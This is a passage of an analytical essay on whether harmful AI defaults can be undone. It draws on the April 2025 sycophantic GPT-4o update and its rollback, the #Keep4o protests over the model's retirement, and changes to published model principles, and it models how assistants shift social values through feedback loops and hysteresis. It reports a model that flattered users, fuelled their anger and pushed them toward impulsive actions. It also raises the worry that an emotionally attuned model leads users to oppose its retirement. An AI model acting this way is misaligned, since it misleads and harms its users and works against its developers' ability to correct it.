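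A bad default is remediable if a better one is feasible and worth the trouble of switching to. There is a good case that most bad AI defaults are remediable, because developers can retrain a model in weeks, users can change its settings or go to a competitor, and companies keep revising their published principles. Three recent cases show how well these remedies work in practice.

### A default that lasted four days

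On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the update flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

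The update had added a new reward to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In Mori and Hisakado's model, this amounts to giving more weight to what users already liked, which raises J if people like what they are used to, and weakening a pull that did not depend on popularity.

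The sycophantic version of ChatGPT did well on OpenAI's formal tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it before the launch seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' ratings. After the launch, users, AI experts and former executives complained, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

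This error was fixable. A better version already existed, restoring it took a day, and some people inside the company had noticed a problem in advance. Users' attachment to the update was little obstacle, probably because few people can get used to a new manner in four days. But fixing the error depended on someone being willing to overrule the ratings, since a company that relied on them alone would have kept the update.

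Restoring the earlier version removed the extra flattery but did not make the model frank. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, still agreed with users most of the time in Naveed and Fain's test.

### A default that people wanted back

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it had been the default for 451 days, longer than any model since the original ChatGPT. ChatGPT users lost access to it without advance notice, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out the next day in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025). Later that day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August every paying user could select it again.

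*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from those days with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% said the writer's work depended on it. Posts that complained of losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make demands about users' rights (28% against 15%). *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) sampled 150 posts and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English posts, so the strength of attachment may have varied between countries.

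We can't tell from these posts how common the attachment was. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who didn't miss GPT-4o had no reason to use the hashtag. OpenAI (2026) reports that by late January 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose the model on a given day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that this could be about 100,000 people. The percentage understates the model's appeal, since only paying customers could choose it.

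This small group still affected the models that everyone else used. OpenAI soon made GPT-5 sound warmer by having it use phrases such as "good question" and "great start" more often, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. (OpenAI said that its tests showed no increase in flattery.) OpenAI later wrote that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This confirms that users' preference for an old model's manner influenced its successors. That step of the value feedback loop has the least evidence. It doesn't show that GPT-4o created the preference, since some of these users may have already liked warmth and stayed with GPT-4o because it was warm.

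But OpenAI also trained its models to discourage emotional reliance. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that scores on a test of this rose from 0.507 for the 15 August version to 0.976 for the 3 October version, where higher is better. Models can evidently become warmer by default while encouraging less dependence.

OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date and 190 days after first removing it. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag, from 6,270 accounts, and found that posting peaked around this second removal. Only 2.3% of the posts that could be interpreted were mainly about alternatives. Among those that gave a reason for keeping the model, 28% said nothing else was equivalent. These percentages are approximate because an AI model classified the posts.

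Lai suggests that people rarely talked of leaving because they saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's service. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. People who switched to another company may also have stopped posting. Some users tried to preserve their companion's personality without relying on OpenAI, by training their own model on GPT-4o's answers. ChatGPT's early imitators had used this technique, called distillation, to get a capable model cheaply.

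So users' attachment delayed the change by six months and affected the models that followed, but did not prevent it. It is harder to say whether the change corrected a problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern. That may be right, but if we treat every objection as a symptom of attachment, no user's objection could count as evidence that the old model was better. Someone who says that GPT-4o helped them through a depression may be describing a real benefit.

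### Rewriting the principles

OpenAI sets out its principles in its Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for how models should behave. It revises the spec frequently. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the 18 August 2026 revision clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which bears on when they should contradict a user, and removed guidance that newer models had made obsolete.

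Anthropic has revised its document less often but more extensively. It published the first constitution for its Claude models in May 2023 and a new one on 21 January 2026. The old instructions had not told Claude enough about how to handle new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026). The new document is 84 pages long and gives reasons for the values it describes, as Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

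In both cases the developer found faults in its own principles and changed them, with no sign that users' attachment to the old wording hindered the change. But revising the text doesn't by itself change a model's default behavior. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering update of April 2025, so the training had gone against a sound written principle.

Dating the change in Claude's defaults by the publication of its constitution would also put the change too late. In late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values, and Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the company had used the document in training. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) identifies it as the text that Anthropic published in January 2026.

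Easy revision also lets a company abandon a good default as quickly as it can correct a bad one, perhaps because users complained. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier revision of the spec, points out that OpenAI had moved its fixed rules inside the chain of command, the ranking that determines whose instructions a model follows. Whoever controls the top level can therefore change all the other rules.

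### What stays behind

In all three cases the developer controlled the thing that needed to change, but a society has more to undo. Some of the users Lai studied had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and had built their work around them, and one called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Programmers who build products on a model can keep an old default even longer. When ChatGPT dropped GPT-4o, a fixed version from November 2024 remained available to them, according to Wu. Text that people wrote with the model's help during its 451 days as the default also remains on the web, where developers may collect it for training.

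If these leftovers reinforce each other strongly enough, undoing the cause of a change in values will not undo the change. This is hysteresis, and we can see how it works in Mori and Hisakado's model. In the earlier example with J = 2.2 and h = 0.5, a society that has settled at the lower attractor gives frank feedback only 5% of the time, although people have independent reasons to prefer frankness.

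Suppose the reasons for frankness become stronger, perhaps because schools start to teach people how to take criticism. As h rises, the curve q(z) moves up, and the lower attractor and the boundary of its basin move towards each other. When h is about 0.68, they meet at a frank share of about 13% and both disappear. The share then climbs to the upper attractor.

The table shows one society as h rises and then falls. J is fixed at 2.2, and each step lasts long enough for the share to settle.

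| h, in order | Frank share |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.65 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 99.7% |
| 0.5 again | 99.5% |
| 0 | 98.6% |
| −0.65 | 91% |
| −0.7 | 0.3% |

When h returns to 0.5, the lower attractor exists again, but the society is no longer near it. Lowering h would send the society back only if h fell below about −0.68. A temporary drop in J can also move the society out of the lower attractor. With h at 0.5, that attractor disappears once J falls below about 1.95, and the society stays frank after J returns to 2.2.

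Hysteresis can help reformers as well as hinder them, because a campaign can have effects that last after it ends. An accident can also have lasting effects, even after it is corrected. For example, a few years of very flattering assistants could leave people in a society inclined to reassure each other long after developers had fixed the assistants.

The temporary change must last long enough, though. Suppose the record holds one year of feedback, each new piece replaces a random old one, and a campaign raises h from 0.5 to 0.8. The share then takes a little over five years to reach 28%, the boundary between the basins at h = 0.5. If the campaign ended after three years, the share would have reached about 14% and would fall back to 5%. If the record held ten years of feedback, the campaign would have to last more than fifty years.

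The April update lasted only days, so it would have had almost no chance to move anyone across a boundary, even in a society with two attractors. GPT-4o was the default for 451 days, which makes it a more serious test, but neither case demonstrates hysteresis. Researchers could have shown hysteresis only by measuring how people gave each other feedback before the model arrived, while they used it, and well after it was gone, and as far as is publicly known, nobody took those measurements.

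### If the loop changes what people want

So far, leaving the lower attractor has looked like an improvement because h was positive, meaning people had their own reasons to prefer frankness. The economists' test similarly assumes that people have their own reasons to prefer one option. A million households that would each gain $100 from another video format know what a better picture is worth to them, and using the worse format doesn't change that. But years of reassurance may change how much people care about frankness.

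Suppose each person gets a payoff of 10 if everyone uses the style that person prefers and 8 if everyone uses the other style. At first, 60% of people prefer frankness. After a generation of reassuring assistants, only 5% do.

| Judged by | Average payoff if all are reassuring | Average payoff if all are frank |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier values | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Later values | 9.9 | 8.1 |

The society has made a mistake according to its earlier values, one worth correcting if the change were easy enough, but according to its later values the correction would do harm however easy it was. Members of the settled society would also report being happier than the earlier society could have been under either style, because they have come to want the same thing.

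If we judge the feedback loop by the values people held before AI, we avoid using the values it produced to justify it. But parents, schools and advertising had shaped those earlier values too, and it isn't obvious why the values of 2022 deserve special authority. Someone who applied this rule in 1800 would have counted as losses many changes that we now regard as moral progress.

Judging by the later values instead allows for the possibility that people learn from experience. Someone who hated blunt criticism at twenty may be grateful for it at forty. But any influence passes this test if it changes people's values enough that they approve of it. A developer could raise its users' satisfaction by making them easier to satisfy, and the ratings would look the same as if the model had improved.

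A third possibility is to call an outcome better only if both the earlier and the later values favour it. In the example, neither style meets this test, but letting each person choose would, if choosing took no effort and nobody minded what others chose. Evidence might also lead both generations to favour the same change. If people in both want their stories to get better, and frank criticism turned out to improve stories more, both would have a reason to want more of it. Naveed and Fain's study of emails found no clear difference. But requiring agreement blocks any change that either side dislikes, including good ones.

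In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues study the same choice for a single person and an AI system. In the usual theory of training, a person's preferences are fixed. Carroll and colleagues let the system change them, and compare eight definitions of serving the person well. Some use the person's preferences at the start, some those at the end, and some those at each moment. A stricter definition allows an influence only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might have. They conclude that each definition either permits influence that people would not want or is too cautious to be useful.

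The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses a related problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted says that it is wonderful and that no human could understand it, but becoming a vampire also changes what a person cares about. You therefore can't use their reports to decide whether you, as you are now, should accept. Paul suggests that because we can't compare the two lives in advance in such cases, we may be choosing whether to discover who we would become.

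Like the vampires, a society in which 95% prefer reassurance is really satisfied, but we can't take its satisfaction as proof that it chose well. Unlike the vampires, its members were never asked whether they wanted to change, and many people can try both reassurance and frankness, because frankness is much less exotic than being a vampire. If people who had spent a year with each style agreed on which was better, regardless of which they had tried first, their judgement would carry more weight than that of people who knew only one. If each preferred the style they had tried last, we would learn that the preference comes mostly from habit.

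The disagreement over GPT-4o has this structure too. Its users judged the replacement by preferences they had partly formed while using it. OpenAI described the reduction in what it considered "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as an improvement, but some of those users rejected that standard. Even without agreeing on whether the attachment was good, both sides might have accepted longer notice and a way to continue old conversations.

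Changed preferences would also make a society harder to move. At h = 0.5, reformers need to raise h by only about 0.18 to eliminate the lower attractor. If decades of reassurance had lowered h to 0, they would need to raise it by 0.68. If h had fallen below −0.68, there would be only one attractor, at almost complete reassurance. By then the society would no longer be stuck in the model's sense, because its members would have strong reasons of their own to stay. An observer who saw only that late stage could not tell whether the society had been trapped or its members had changed their minds.

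### What safeguards would do to the loop

Keeping a society from settling on a set of values too early is easier than deciding afterwards whether it should leave them. Proposed safeguards change J, h or the length of the record, and few have had any real test.

Developers could weaken the feedback by reserving part of the training data for writing by people whom models have not influenced. With J = 2.2 and h = 0.5, the lower attractor disappears if about 7% of all feedback comes from people who ignore the record and are frank 73% of the time, the rate that h = 0.5 alone would produce. With J = 3, it takes about 21%. These fractions are small, but they count only people whom models have not influenced, even indirectly. Experiments on recursive training, such as those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, support keeping old human text as a protection against declining quality, but they did not involve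 users whose values could change.

Several independent models could keep different groups of users at different attractors, so that people who wanted to leave one set of values could see another in practice, although this would not lower J within any one group. The models would have to learn from different people and different text, and the similarity of current models' answers suggests that they don't. Qiu and colleagues also mention abilities that models acquire independently of humans as a force that could work against lock-in, but learning to prove theorems by itself doesn't teach a model how people should criticise each other.

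Varying an assistant's defaults would address the cause more directly. Suppose that an assistant opened with criticism half the time, whatever the balance in its training data. The assistant's share of the influence on people would then no longer follow the majority. If that share were more than about 11%, J would in effect fall from 2.2 to below 1.95, and the lower attractor would disappear. The drawback is that some users would get the style that suits them less. Varying the defaults randomly would also let a developer measure how people respond to each style, which is impossible while everyone gets the same one.

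OpenAI has introduced a milder version. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first statement after the April rollback, the company acknowledged that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users and promised a choice of several. Users of the newer models can select a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust the warmth. This lets people follow their preferences, but those who never open the settings still share one default. Willison notes that when ChatGPT offered a menu of models, many people stayed with GPT-4o. Varying the answers people rate may be a more reliable way to vary what they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues did this by asking a model for answers with diverse values.

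Monitoring alone doesn't change the loop, and it may give little warning if it tracks only the balance of values. As h rises from 0.5 to 0.65 at J = 2.2, the lower attractor moves only from 5% to 9%, although the society is then very close to a jump to nearly 100%. But by then the share takes more than twice as long to recover from a small disturbance. Developers might therefore learn more from how quickly users' preferences return to normal after a short-lived change, such as the April update, than from a yearly survey. OpenAI took a simpler approach, saying it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block its release.

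Delays and reversible changes limit how much a bad default can change people's values before someone notices. OpenAI also said that it might offer some updates first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback. These trials would have to last longer than usual, because the April update pleased its first testers and the harm that the trials are meant to detect comes from repeated use. Volunteers may also like novelty more than most people do.

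Keeping the previous version ready is the only one of these safeguards that has clearly worked on a default already in use, since it let OpenAI undo the April update in about a day. Advance notice has a weaker record. GPT-4o's users had no notice in August 2025 and two weeks' notice in February 2026, yet Wu found more protest the second time. This isn't a fair test, because the movement had had six months to organise and everyone knew the second removal was meant to be final. Lai recommends archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry part of a relationship over to a new one. These would make a change easier for people attached to the old default, but they would also preserve some of the habits the change was meant to end.
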